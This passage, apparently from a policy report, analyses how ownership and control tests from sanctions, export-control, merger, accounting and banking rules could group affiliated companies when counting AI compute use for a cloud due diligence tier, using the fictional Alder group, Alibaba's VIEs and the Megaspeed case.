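| X owns 50% of A, which owns 50% of B | 25% | 50% | B is blocked |
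| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | 30% | 50% | B is blocked |
| X owns 50% of A and 50% of B, which each own 25% of C | 25% | 50% | C is blocked |
| X owns 50% of A and 25% of B, which each own 25% of C | 18.75% | 25% | C is not blocked |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, which each own 50% of C | 25% | 0% | C is not blocked |

In the top row, X owns half of A, which makes A a blocked person. A owns half of B, so B is blocked too. In the bottom row, X's multiplied share is also 25 percent, but X owns too little of A and B to make either of them blocked, so OFAC ignores their stakes in C.

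*OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*, a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that a blocked company's holdings count in full, while those of a company less than 50 percent owned by a blocked person don't count at all, not even in proportion to that person's stake. Holdings count in full because if a blocked person owns half of company A, A is itself treated as blocked. Americans then have to freeze everything A owns, including all its shares in company B, not just half of them.

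Multiplying the percentages would also make the rule easy to avoid. A blocked person could set up a chain of five companies, each owning half of the next, and have a calculated share of only 3 percent in the last one despite a half interest at every step. But ignoring smaller stakes can understate a person's interest. If X owns 30 percent of C directly and 49 percent of A, and A owns the other 70 percent of C, X has an economic interest of about 64 percent in C. OFAC counts only the 30 percent, so C isn't blocked.

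OFAC adds blocked persons' stakes together even when the owners have no connection to each other. If X and another blocked person, Y, each own 25 percent of a company, the company is blocked. OFAC introduced this rule in its 2014 guidance.

A fixed ownership threshold gives owners a reason to sell shares to get below it. In January 2019, OFAC lifted sanctions on the Russian energy company En+ after Oleg Deripaska, a sanctioned businessman, agreed to cut his stake from about 70 percent to under 45 percent. OFAC also required changes to the board and to voting rights, presumably because a shareholder with 45 percent can still have considerable influence.

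### The Commerce Department's version

The Commerce Department's Entity List used to restrict a listed company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless the department listed them too. A listed company could set up new subsidiaries faster than officials could list them.

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced this with a 50 percent test modeled on the Treasury's. It extended license requirements to foreign companies in which listed parties, alone or together, directly or indirectly own 50 percent or more. It applied to the Entity List, a list of military end users, and people and companies under certain Treasury sanctions. It did not apply to two other Commerce lists, one of companies that officials have been unable to verify and one of those that have lost their export privileges.

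BIS adds owners' stakes together and traces ownership through chains of companies, as the Treasury does. In an example from BIS, Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and Company B owns 15 percent. Both owners are on the Entity List, but officials normally refuse licenses for A and decide case by case for B. Together they own half of C, so C is subject to A's stricter terms, and would be even if the two stakes were swapped. C also owns half of Company D, so the same terms extend to D.

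A company blocked by the Treasury loses access to its property and to nearly all business with Americans, while the Affiliates Rule required a license for exports to a company it covered. An affiliate could also ask the government for an exclusion. The rule covered only foreign companies, so it didn't apply to a US subsidiary of a listed Chinese company. A due diligence tier that covers domestic customers couldn't copy that limit.

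A company less than half owned by listed parties falls outside the Affiliates Rule even if a listed party controls it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, though exporters are supposed to investigate such ties.

A 60-day license would have eased the change for some joint ventures. It covered ventures between a listed company's affiliate and a partner from the United States or an allied country, unless listed owners also held half or more of the partner's shares. So officials had recognized that when a listed company owns half of a business, the other owner may have done nothing wrong.

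BIS expected only about 245 extra license applications a year from all the changes. That may understate the rule's reach, since an exporter can drop a customer instead of applying for a license.

BIS's Affiliates Rule was in effect only from September 29 to November 9, 2025, according to the National Law Review. The government then suspended it as part of a trade deal between the United States and China, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the restrictions to return automatically on November 10, 2026. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is suspended, not repealed, and will presumably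 come back in January unless the government acts again.

### From a status to a sum

Both 50 percent rules only pass a status down from an owner, which isn't enough for counting compute. Suppose the Alder companies are all foreign and the Affiliates Rule is in force. If Commerce lists Alder Holdings, the restrictions extend to Alder Labs, Birch and Cedar. If it lists Alder Labs instead, they extend to no other company in the group, because Alder Labs owns none of the others. BIS only advises caution with a listed company's parent.

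Under a compute tier, a group's total has to be the same whichever company signs the contract. If Birch is the customer, the provider must trace ownership up from Birch to Alder Holdings and then down to Alder Labs and Cedar. A drafter therefore has to specify where the tracing starts, which the 50 percent rules take from a list. The natural choice is the company at the top of the ownership chain.

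From there, the grouping can proceed in rounds:

$$G_0=\{h\},\qquad G_{k+1}=G_k\cup\Big\{\,j:\sum_{i\in G_k}s_{ij}\ge 0.5\Big\}$$

Here $h$ is the top company and $s_{ij}$ is the fraction of company $j$ that company $i$ owns. Each round adds every company in which the existing members together own at least half, and the process stops when a round adds nothing. The final group is the set $F$ in the counting rule, and the provider adds up its members' operations. Starting with Alder Holdings, one round adds Alder Labs, Birch and Cedar. Elm stays out because the group owns none of its shares.

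The formula adds only the stakes of owners inside the group. The Treasury can add the stakes of unrelated owners because all of them are on a list. Without a list, adding unrelated owners' stakes makes no sense, since the owners of any company together hold 100 percent of it. If two unrelated companies own 35 and 15 percent of a third, its compute shouldn't count toward either.

Because the rule adds up operations, it also has to require that each one counts only once within a group. The status rules don't need this requirement, because a company blocked for two reasons is still just blocked. If Alder Labs and Birch each owned 25 percent of Cedar, a program that followed every ownership path from Alder Holdings would reach Cedar twice and might add 8×10^25 operations instead of 4×10^25. Birch's operations could also be counted twice if Birch reported its own usage and Alder Holdings reported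 a group figure that already included it.

Counting the same compute in two groups is harder to avoid. Dogwood Corp owns the other half of Cedar, so Cedar's 4×10^25 operations also count toward Dogwood's total. If Dogwood and its other subsidiaries use 7×10^25 operations, Dogwood's total is 1.1×10^26, the same as Alder's. The two totals add up to 2.2×10^26, although the companies in them performed only 1.8×10^26.

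This does little harm in a due diligence tier, but a regulator that added up group totals to estimate an industry's compute use would get too high a figure.

A worse mistake would be to merge groups that share a member. If all companies affiliated with Cedar counted as one customer, Alder and Dogwood would be combined even though they may be competitors. If Dogwood half-owned another venture with a third company, that company's group would be added too. Large companies often have several joint ventures, so a few such links could turn much of an industry into one customer. Each group should include a top company and the companies below it, but never extend back up through a shared subsidiary to another owner. Cedar could then get the higher of its two groups' tiers, much as Company C gets the stricter of its two owners' terms in Commerce's example.

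### Thresholds from 10 percent to more than half

A lower ownership threshold allows one company to belong to more groups. A company can have only one owner with more than 50 percent, but it can have up to two with 50 percent or more, four with 25 percent or more, and ten with 10 percent or more.

| US rule | Stake | Effect | Most owners who can qualify separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | More than 50% | The parent usually includes the subsidiary's figures in its own | 1 |
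| Treasury and Commerce 50 percent rules | 50% or more | The owner's restrictions extend to the company | 2 |
| Merger notification | 50% or more | The company belongs to the owner's group | 2 |
| Beneficial ownership | 25% or more | A bank must identify the individual | 4 |
| Commodity position limits | 10% or more | The owner adds the company's positions to its own, with exemptions | 10 |

"More than 50 percent" and "50 percent or more" differ only when an owner holds exactly half of a company, as is often the case in joint ventures. Requiring more than 50 percent prevents double counting among groups, because two owners can't both have a majority. But it also leaves Cedar in neither owner's group, and two companies could exploit this by putting compute into several half-owned ventures.

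The 25 percent threshold is used to identify a company's owners. Since 2018, US banks have had to identify every individual who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account, plus one person who runs it. Many companies also had to report their owners directly to the government at the same threshold until 2025, when FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, exempted domestic companies. These rules don't require banks to add together companies that share an owner. If 25 percent were used to group companies, it would link them through minority owners with no real say and miss all the owners of a company split equally among five people.

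Commodity position limits are a closer parallel because they add up quantities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, limits the speculative position one trader can hold in certain commodities. Anyone who owns 10 percent or more of a trading company must in principle count all of that company's positions, not just a tenth of them. If the limit is 1,000 contracts, an investor who owns 10 percent of each of two companies holding 600 contracts each is over the limit, with a total of 1,200.

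Such a low threshold would be unworkable without exemptions. An owner doesn't have to add the positions together if the two companies trade independently. This means that neither knows the other's trading decisions, they develop their trading systems separately, they share no staff who control trades, and they have written procedures that keep their information separate.

A compute tier would need something similar, as ownership stakes in AI companies show. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, according to court documents reported that year. With a 10 percent threshold, OpenAI's compute would count toward Microsoft and Anthropic's toward Google, although Google and Anthropic sell competing models. Only OpenAI's compute would count toward its investor if the threshold were 25 percent, and neither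 company's would if it were 50 percent.

An exemption for independent development could require separate staff, models, data and training plans, but it would be harder to apply than the trading exemption. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so it would know something about Anthropic's computing even if its own model developers never saw the records. Someone would have to check that separation, and a cloud provider is badly placed to inspect two customers' internal procedures.

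For a due diligence tier, 50 percent ownership seems a better starting point than 10 percent. BIS asked for comments on whether the Affiliates Rule's threshold should be lower, but that rule concerns owners on U.S. restricted-party lists, which may try to get restricted chips through any company they have a stake in. Most corporate shareholders have no such motive, so that reason for a lower threshold doesn't apply to them.

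### Two ultimate parents

The US merger notification rules group companies in nearly the way a compute tier should. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government in advance, and for some deals this duty depends on the size of the group on each side. A group consists of an ultimate parent, which no other entity controls, and everything that parent controls, so sister companies belong to the same group. Owning 50 percent or more of a corporation's voting shares is enough to control it.

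In the official example of a 50-50 venture, P and Q each own half of R, so both are ultimate parents of R, and R belongs to both groups. When the rules require adding up a group's sales and assets, they call for "nonduplicative" amounts, so R counts in full, but only once, in each group's total. Applying the same rule to compute would put all of Cedar's operations in both Alder's total and Dogwood's.

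An individual can also be an ultimate parent under the merger rules. Suppose a founder owns 60 percent of two AI developers that each use 6×10^25 operations. A compute rule that treats the founder as the parent would count them as one customer using 1.2×10^26 operations, while a rule that stops at the highest company would count them as two separate customers.

Export controls also use the term "ultimate parent", but to decide which country a company belongs to. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed place. The exporter traces the buyer's ownership up to the top company and checks where that company has its headquarters. Sending these chips to a data center company in Singapore with a Chinese ultimate parent requires a license, even if the data center company has never operated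 in China.

The AI Diffusion Rule accidentally put the headquarters requirement in doubt. It moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a worldwide license system that Commerce then declined to enforce, so exporters asked whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, stated that it still applied. Commerce's promise not to enforce covered only chips for companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in the listed places.

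The guidance allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that the guidance did not define such operators or give a timetable. The headquarters test stayed in effect after the repeal of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

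According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the May guidance doesn't expressly say whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, a question that came up early on. The guidance refers to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" in the listed countries, but the plural may only match the plural "entities". The guidance also gives no percentage for deciding who is a parent.

If an American company and a Chinese company each owned half of a data center company in Malaysia, it would have two ultimate parents under the merger rules. It might then qualify for the American exemption from the November rule's license requirement for Malaysia, but still need a license because of its Chinese owner. If only a majority owner counts as a parent, the company would have none, and would need a license because it is in Malaysia.

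If the partner were Japanese instead of Chinese, the answer would determine whether the venture needs a license at all. The venture might be exempt if one American ultimate parent is enough, but not if a parent must hold a majority stake.

The wording also varies between rules. The January 2026 chip rule omits the word "ultimate", keeping a presumption of denial for companies outside the listed countries that have "a parent company" headquartered in one of them (Federal Register, 2026). Read literally, this would include a Vietnamese company whose immediate parent is Chinese, even if its ultimate parent is American.

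The rules for a compute tier must define how large a stake makes one company another's parent, and whether a company can have two parents. Adding up usage doesn't require knowing where the top company has its headquarters.

### Counting all of a company or only a share

All the rules above treat a company as entirely in or entirely out of the group. The alternative is to count usage in proportion to ownership:

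$$C_h=\sum_i e_{hi}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the compute company $i$ used and $e_{hi}$ is the fraction of that company the top company owns. Shares multiply along a chain of ownership, and shares held through different chains add up. If Birch owned the 50 percent stake in Cedar, Alder Holdings would own 60 percent of 50 percent, or 30 percent, of Cedar. Cedar would then add 1.2×10^25 operations to Alder's total, compared with all 4×10^25 under the Treasury's method.

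In carbon accounting, the 2004 edition of the GHG Protocol, a widely used standard, lets a company report either its equity share of each operation's emissions or all the emissions of the operations it controls. European merger law uses a compromise between these approaches for joint ventures. When the European Commission calculates a group's turnover, it generally divides the turnover of a venture with outside partners equally among the companies that jointly control it.

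The choice changes the Alder result as follows, in units of 10^25 operations. The figures include usage at both providers.

| Method | Alder Labs | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All usage, if Alder owns more than 50% | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| All usage, if Alder owns 50% or more | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All usage of majority-owned companies, half of Cedar's | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
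| Proportional shares | 4 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 7.8 |

The group exceeds the compute threshold of 10^26 only under the "50 percent or more" rule. Lowering the ownership threshold to 25 or 10 percent would make no difference, because Alder has no stakes between 10 and 50 percent.

Proportional counting has two advantages. It would divide Cedar's operations evenly between Alder and Dogwood, so nobody would count them twice, and small share sales would have small effects. If Alder sold a tenth of a percent of Cedar, its total would fall by 4×10^22 operations. Under a "50 percent or more" rule, the same sale would remove 4×10^25 operations and take the group out of the tier.

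But ownership shares are a poor measure of who can use the chips. With 60 percent of Birch, Alder Holdings can normally appoint the board and decide how Birch uses all its computing, including the part that a proportional count assigns to minority shareholders. If a group's parent owned 60 percent of each of two subsidiaries, and each subsidiary used 8×10^25 operations, the group's proportional total would be 9.6×10^25. The group would stay out of the tier even though the parent could direct all 1.6×10^26 operations.

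Proportional counting has the opposite problem with investment funds. A fund that owned 5 percent of each of 25 developers that each used 10^26 operations would have a proportional total of 1.25×10^26 operations, even though it couldn't decide how any of the chips were used. Counting only stakes above a minimum size would exclude such funds, but totals would then jump when a stake crossed the minimum, which proportional counting otherwise avoids.

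Proportional counting also requires more precise information. To apply a majority test, the provider only needs to know whether Alder owns more than 50 percent of Birch. To calculate a proportional total, it needs the exact percentage for every link in every ownership chain, and has to update those percentages whenever shares change hands.

Full counting at 50 percent or more therefore suits a due diligence tier better, although it probably overstates Alder's control over Cedar. Alder can block Cedar's decisions but needs Dogwood's agreement to use Cedar's chips for its own projects. The overstatement would mean some extra questions for Alder, while leaving Cedar out of both groups would omit its computing from both owners' totals. If crossing the threshold meant a refused sale, the European compromise would be easier to defend, and it would keep Alder below the threshold at 9×10^25.

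## Control by contract or influence without majority ownership

Alder Holdings controls Elm by contract and can decide how Elm uses its chips, but it owns no shares in Elm. No ownership threshold, however low, would therefore add Elm's 2×10^25 operations to Alder's total. A counting rule that includes companies like Elm has to define control, which is harder than setting an ownership percentage.

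### How Alibaba controls companies it doesn't own

China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses. Chinese technology companies that want foreign investors often get around the restriction with a variable interest entity (VIE), a company they control through contracts instead of shares.

In the usual structure, foreign investors buy shares in a holding company, often registered in the Cayman Islands, which wholly owns a subsidiary in China. A separate Chinese company, the VIE, holds the restricted licenses and runs the business. A few Chinese citizens, usually founders or managers, hold the VIE's shares as nominees. Contracts give the subsidiary the VIE's profits and the power to make the VIE's decisions.

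Alibaba (2026) says in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that neither it nor its shareholders own equity in its VIEs, which include Alibaba Cloud Computing, part of its cloud business. Most of Alibaba's VIEs have extra layers between the VIE and the nominees. Typically, a Chinese holding company owns the VIE, and two partnerships each own half of the holding company. The partners are Chinese citizens from Alibaba's management and its inner circle of senior staff. Alibaba names the same four people for the cloud company and for the companies behind its shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall.

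| Contract | What Alibaba's subsidiary gets |
|---|---|
| Loan | A say in how the VIE's owners use the money it lends them |
| Call option | The exclusive right to put new capital into the VIE and have the existing capital reduced |
| Proxy | The owners' votes, including votes on directors |
| Pledge | The owners' stakes as security if they break the contracts |
| Services | A fee that takes nearly all of the VIE's profit |

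In the year to March 2026, Alibaba's major VIEs received 119.6 billion yuan from outside customers, about 12 percent of the group's revenue. They paid Alibaba's subsidiaries 21.5 billion yuan, or $3.1 billion, in technical service fees. These fees turned what would have been an operating profit of 21.3 billion yuan into a loss of 0.2 billion.

A test based on share ownership misses the link between Alibaba and the cloud company. A provider that traced the cloud company's shares upward would find two partnerships that each own half, and might treat them as the ultimate parents. If it instead traced shareholdings down from Alibaba, it would never reach the cloud company.

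Alibaba warns that contracts may give it less effective control than shares would, and that no Chinese court has tested them. If the nominees refused to cooperate, Alibaba would have to go to court or arbitration. This risk is serious for investors but matters little when assigning a compute tier, which depends on who directs the computing now.

### What consolidated accounts include

Alibaba's consolidated accounts, which combine a parent's figures with those of the companies it controls, do include the VIEs. US accounting rules require a company to consolidate a VIE if it is the "primary beneficiary". That takes both of the following:

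- power over the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE.

A bank that lends to a VIE may have a lot to lose, but it doesn't have to consolidate the VIE because it doesn't normally run it. A hired manager who runs the VIE doesn't have to consolidate it either if the manager has little at stake.

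At most one company can be the primary beneficiary of a variable interest entity (VIE), so the test avoids counting the same compute in two groups. But if two unrelated companies must agree on every important decision, neither consolidates the VIE, and its compute is counted in neither total.

A compute tier could count every company in the parent's consolidated accounts. The parent has already decided which companies to include, and in a listed group an auditor has checked that decision. Alder would include Elm if the contracts also gave Alder a significant share of Elm's profits or losses.

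Published accounts are less useful for identifying a particular customer. Alibaba's corporate chart names only representative subsidiaries and VIEs, and its separate VIE figures omit many others that it considers immaterial to the group. A company that is immaterial to investors could still use enough compute to matter for due diligence. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the 10^26 operations in the H100 example would cost about $290 million, only 0.2 percent of Alibaba's annual revenue. Many private groups publish no accounts at all. A provider would therefore need to get the full list of consolidated companies from the customer.

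### Legal tests of control

Lawmakers in other fields have written tests that range from a bare percentage to almost any form of power.

| Test | What links two companies | Would it link Elm to Alder? |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury 50 percent rule | Ownership of half or more | No |
| California's SB 53 | One controls the other, or the same person controls both | Probably |
| EU sanctions | Ownership of half or more, or a listed sign of control | Yes |
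| UK sanctions | More than half the shares or votes, the right to choose most directors, or the practical ability to get one's way | Yes |
| US foreign-investment review | Power to decide important matters, by almost any means | Yes |

The Treasury says its 50 percent rule applies to ownership, not control. A company that a blocked person controls with a 40 percent stake isn't automatically blocked, although the Treasury advises caution and can add the company to its list by name. The simple rule is workable because officials can use the list to deal with exceptions one at a time. A compute tier has no such list unless a regulator creates one.

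SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, but it doesn't define control. US securities rules use the same phrase and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. That definition would cover Elm. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law doesn't add the affiliates' compute to the developer's, so a drafter who copied its definition of an affiliate to count compute would be using it for a new purpose.

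The EU's sanctions guidance gives several signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board, a contractual right to dominant influence, and running several businesses as one while publishing consolidated accounts. If any one of the signs is present, the EU presumes control unless someone shows otherwise. The list also includes the right to use all or part of a company's assets. That sign would make no sense in a cloud rule, because every customer that rents chips has a right to use some of the provider's assets and so would be presumed to control the provider.

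The UK test is more open-ended. A person controls a company if it's reasonable to expect that they could, by any means, get it to act as they wish in most cases or in significant respects. In *Litasco v Der Mond Oil* (2023), an English judge narrowed this somewhat, holding that the test covers influence a person already has and not influence they could acquire.

When the United States reviews foreign investments for security risks, it defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide important matters for a company, such as its major spending, its significant contracts or the appointment of its officers. That power can come from a dominant minority stake, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements to act together. This definition comes closest to what a compute tier needs, because a large computing contract is usually a significant one.

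In its November 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security adds a control check to the test of where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Chip exporters and data centers must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. Suppose a Singapore company has a Singaporean owner, but a contract requires it to follow a Chinese company's instructions. The checks should uncover the contract, though it is less clear whether the Chinese company would then count as the "ultimate parent."

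### Companies with the same owner that operate separately

A control test groups companies that a share-ownership test would leave out. US bank regulation has a test that does the opposite, treating companies with the same owner as separate. Banks need to know when two companies count as one because the $10,000 threshold for cash reports applies to each person.

Under FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), a bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. It combines their transactions only if information it learns in the ordinary course of business suggests otherwise. Signs include shared employees at a shared address, or one business repeatedly paying another's bills. In FinCEN's example, Companies A and B share an owner and an address and constantly mix their funds. An employee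 of A deposits $6,000, an employee of B deposits $5,000 the same day, and the bank reports the combined $11,000.

FinCEN repeated the presumption in 2018. According to Bankers Compliance's *CTRs*, banks should assume independence "unless there is an affirmative reason to believe otherwise".

A cloud provider could look for similar signs, such as the same engineers logging in to both companies' accounts, one company paying the other's invoices, or a saved model moving from one account to the other. In the Alder case, provider P would first treat Alder Labs and Birch as separate customers, with 4×10^25 and 3×10^25 operations. If it found such signs, it would count their operations together, for a total of 7×10^25.

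The presumption suits banks, because many small-business owners have several unrelated shops and a bank sees their payments every day. It suits compute less well, because a developer could easily give two subsidiaries different addresses and billing accounts while their common parent still chose both companies' training runs. It would be safer for the provider to presume the opposite and combine majority-owned companies unless they show that they develop their models independently.

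FinCEN also tells banks to combine the companies' transactions "going forward". Leaving out earlier transactions makes little difference when the window lasts one day, but with a twelve-month window, leaving out past usage could keep the companies below the threshold for months, as it could after a merger.

### Five borderline ties

The tests give different results when the tie between two companies is looser than a full set of VIE contracts. In the table, "power by any means" refers to an open test like the UK's.

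| Tie | Half or more of the shares | US consolidated accounts | Power by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30 percent stake with a veto over selling the company or issuing new shares | No | No | Probably not |
| 15 percent of the shares, with ten votes each | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sole lender with no say in management | No | No | Possibly |
| Buyer of 90 percent of the company's output | No | No | Possibly |
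| Former parent, one month after the sale | No | Usually not | Depends on the remaining ties |

Start-up investors often hold vetoes. US foreign-investment rules treat some of them, such as a veto over selling all the company's assets, as ordinary minority-investor protections that don't amount to control by themselves. A veto over the annual computing budget is different because it would let the investor stop a training run, though not start one or choose what to train. That power alone seems too limited to justify counting all of the developer's usage as the investor's, but the case that the investor has control would be much stronger if it also picked the chief executive.

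With dual-class shares, some shares have more votes than others. A holder with 15 percent of the shares and ten votes per share has about 64 percent of the votes if all other shares have one vote each. A rule can cover this case by counting votes as well as shares.

A test based on shareholder votes would still miss some arrangements. Alibaba has only one class of shares, with one vote each, but a group of senior staff called the Alibaba Partnership has special rights to nominate directors. The Hong Kong stock exchange's rules treat those rights as a form of weighted voting, so a compute rule should also consider who chooses most of the board.

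An individual with extra votes changes a compute total only if they control at least two companies that use compute, as the founder in the earlier example did by owning a majority of each of two developers.

A sole lender can shut a company down by refusing to lend more. Under the UK wording, someone could argue that the borrower will therefore do what the lender wants. The accounting test more clearly rules out control, because the lender is exposed to losses but lacks power over the business. That may change if the loan agreement lets the lender approve each training run.

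A dominant customer has similar influence over its supplier. A company that labels data for one AI developer may follow that developer's wishes on almost everything, but most of its computing might be for payroll and email. Here it's better to count computing toward whoever it is done for. The developer's total would then include any model training the supplier does at the developer's instruction, but not the supplier's other computing.

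A recently sold subsidiary may keep using its former parent's staff, software and money for months. FinCEN's signs are useful because they describe how companies operate, regardless of who owns them. A rule could keep counting the two companies' compute together until the former subsidiary has its own staff with access to the cloud account and pays its own bills. After a genuine sale, the company might meet these conditions in a few months, while after a sham sale it would have trouble meeting them at all.

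### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, combines the last three of these ties. US authorities are investigating whether it broke export controls. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that the investigation also covers its ownership structure. The Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation, according to the joint government statement in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). As of late November 2026, nobody had found that Megaspeed broke the rules.

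Thairath Online reports that 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, sold Megaspeed about five months after the United States introduced its chip controls. The buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, which sold it in November 2023 to a Singapore shell company owned by a Singaporean businessman. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) identifies the new parent as Swiftdata. Liang (2026) reports in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* that another company occupies Swiftdata's registered address.

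So a test based on share ownership would put Megaspeed in Swiftdata's group and would show no link to 7Road. The address would give a provider good reason to ask who makes the decisions, though it doesn't prove who does.

Megaspeed's tie to Alibaba is financial. Corporate records obtained for *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) show that in June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. The pledge protects Apex if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations, and it was still active on November 11, 2026.

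AsiaOne cites an unnamed person as saying that Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity, and that such prepayments are common in the industry. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba may have used Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases.

Even if the allegation were true, paying for the chips wouldn't by itself make Alibaba the primary beneficiary under US accounting rules. Apex could lose money if Megaspeed failed, but none of these reports shows that it could choose Megaspeed's directors or run its business. A UK-style test might link the two companies, since a customer that has prepaid billions and holds security over the equipment can presumably get its way on many decisions.

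Apex's own compute total doesn't depend on the answer. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of Megaspeed's internal records, which repeatedly list Apex as a customer. One Apex deal, listed at $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity, or 4.5×10^19 operations per second. The article doesn't give the number format, but it was probably 16-bit. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 systems in July 2025, and 249 racks of 72 B300 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of exactly 44,820 petaflops. The Apex deal and the Speedmatrix order may well cover the same machines.

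At 40 percent utilization, that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about 65 days and 5.7×10^26 in a year. If Apex used it that way, Apex would pass the threshold as an ordinary customer, and Alibaba's total would include the operations because Alibaba owns Apex. Whether Alibaba controlled Megaspeed would matter only for computing that Megaspeed did for itself, because the compute it rents out belongs in the totals of the customers that use it.

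Reuters couldn't establish which of the deals went ahead or who ultimately used the equipment, so this is an estimate of what one contract allowed, not of what Apex did.

The records also include about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies. If one company rents chips from the other and then rents them out to Apex, the same operations appear on two invoices. The rule should count them once, toward the final customer's total.

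On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and Megaspeed's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to the Entity List, AsiaOne reports. The department cited a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diverting chips. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed has described its business as lawful. It is investigating its own compliance with export controls, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

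Commerce listed the companies by name, with good reason, since BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule. If that rule returns in January 2027, Swiftdata's listing will also cover any other foreign company it owns at least half of, probably including Megaspeed's Australian subsidiary. The pledge still wouldn't extend Apex's listing to Speedmatrix, because a lender doesn't own the assets a borrower has pledged.

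### Catching more cases or giving a predictable answer

A broad control test catches more of the companies that a share test misses, but its result is harder to predict. A customer can check in a minute whether it owns half of another company. A law firm may need several weeks to decide whether the customer could get its way "in significant respects", and two cloud providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same customer. If providers are penalized only when they fail to identify a link, they will probably combine companies when in doubt.

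Even in a due diligence tier, where mistakes cost less than under a license rule, it seems unwise to give providers the UK test. A tier could instead link companies on any one of a few facts that a customer can state and a provider can check:

- one company has half or more of the other's shares or votes
- it can appoint most of the other's board
- it includes the other in its consolidated accounts
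- a contract lets it decide how the other uses its computing power.

These four would cover Alibaba's VIEs, the shareholder with extra votes and Elm, but not a lender or customer that informally controls a company's decisions. A regulator could handle such cases by written decision, much as the Treasury and Commerce do when they list a company by name.

Adding Elm changes the Alder group's total as follows, in units of 10^25 operations. The threshold is 10.

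| Companies and work counted | Without Elm | With Elm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies Alder owns more than half of | 7 | 9 | Below either way |
| The same, plus half of Cedar | 9 | 11 | Elm puts the group in the tier |
| Companies Alder owns half or more of | 11 | 13 | Above either way |
| The same, without Birch's inference | 9 | 11 | Elm puts the group in the tier |

A dispute over Elm's contracts would not affect the tier under the two simplest ownership rules, but it would decide the tier under a rule that counted only half of a joint venture's compute or exempted inference.

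## Whether state-owned firms of one government are one customer

An ownership test works poorly when the owner is a government. Many governments own banks, telecom companies, universities and laboratories. If a provider treats all of these as one customer, then in a large country that customer will always be in the top tier. If the provider ignores state ownership when grouping companies, a government could divide one AI program among several companies and keep each of them under the threshold.

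Four fictional state bodies in the same country show the difference, with the tier again starting above 10^26 operations in twelve months.

| Body | Owner | Operations in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Fir, a telecom company | National asset agency | 5×10^25 |
| Ginkgo, a bank | National asset agency | 3×10^25 |
| Hazel, a laboratory | Science ministry | 6×10^25 |
| Juniper, an AI company | A province | 7×10^25 |

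Hazel and Juniper both work on a national AI program, which accounts for 4×10^25 of Hazel's operations and 5×10^25 of Juniper's. Fir and Ginkgo do not work on it. None of the four enters the tier alone, but their combined total is 2.1×10^26.

### Europe's independence test

The European Union reviews a merger only if the companies have enough turnover, so the European Commission sometimes has to decide whether to count a state-owned company's turnover alone or with that of its sister companies. It asks whether the company makes its own decisions.

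The best-known case involves China General Nuclear (CGN), which agreed in 2015 to invest with the French company EDF in three planned British nuclear power plants. EU review applied only if each side had more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and CGN alone had less. But Central SASAC, the Chinese agency that holds the central government's companies, owned 90 percent of CGN. Adding those companies' turnover would take CGN over the threshold.

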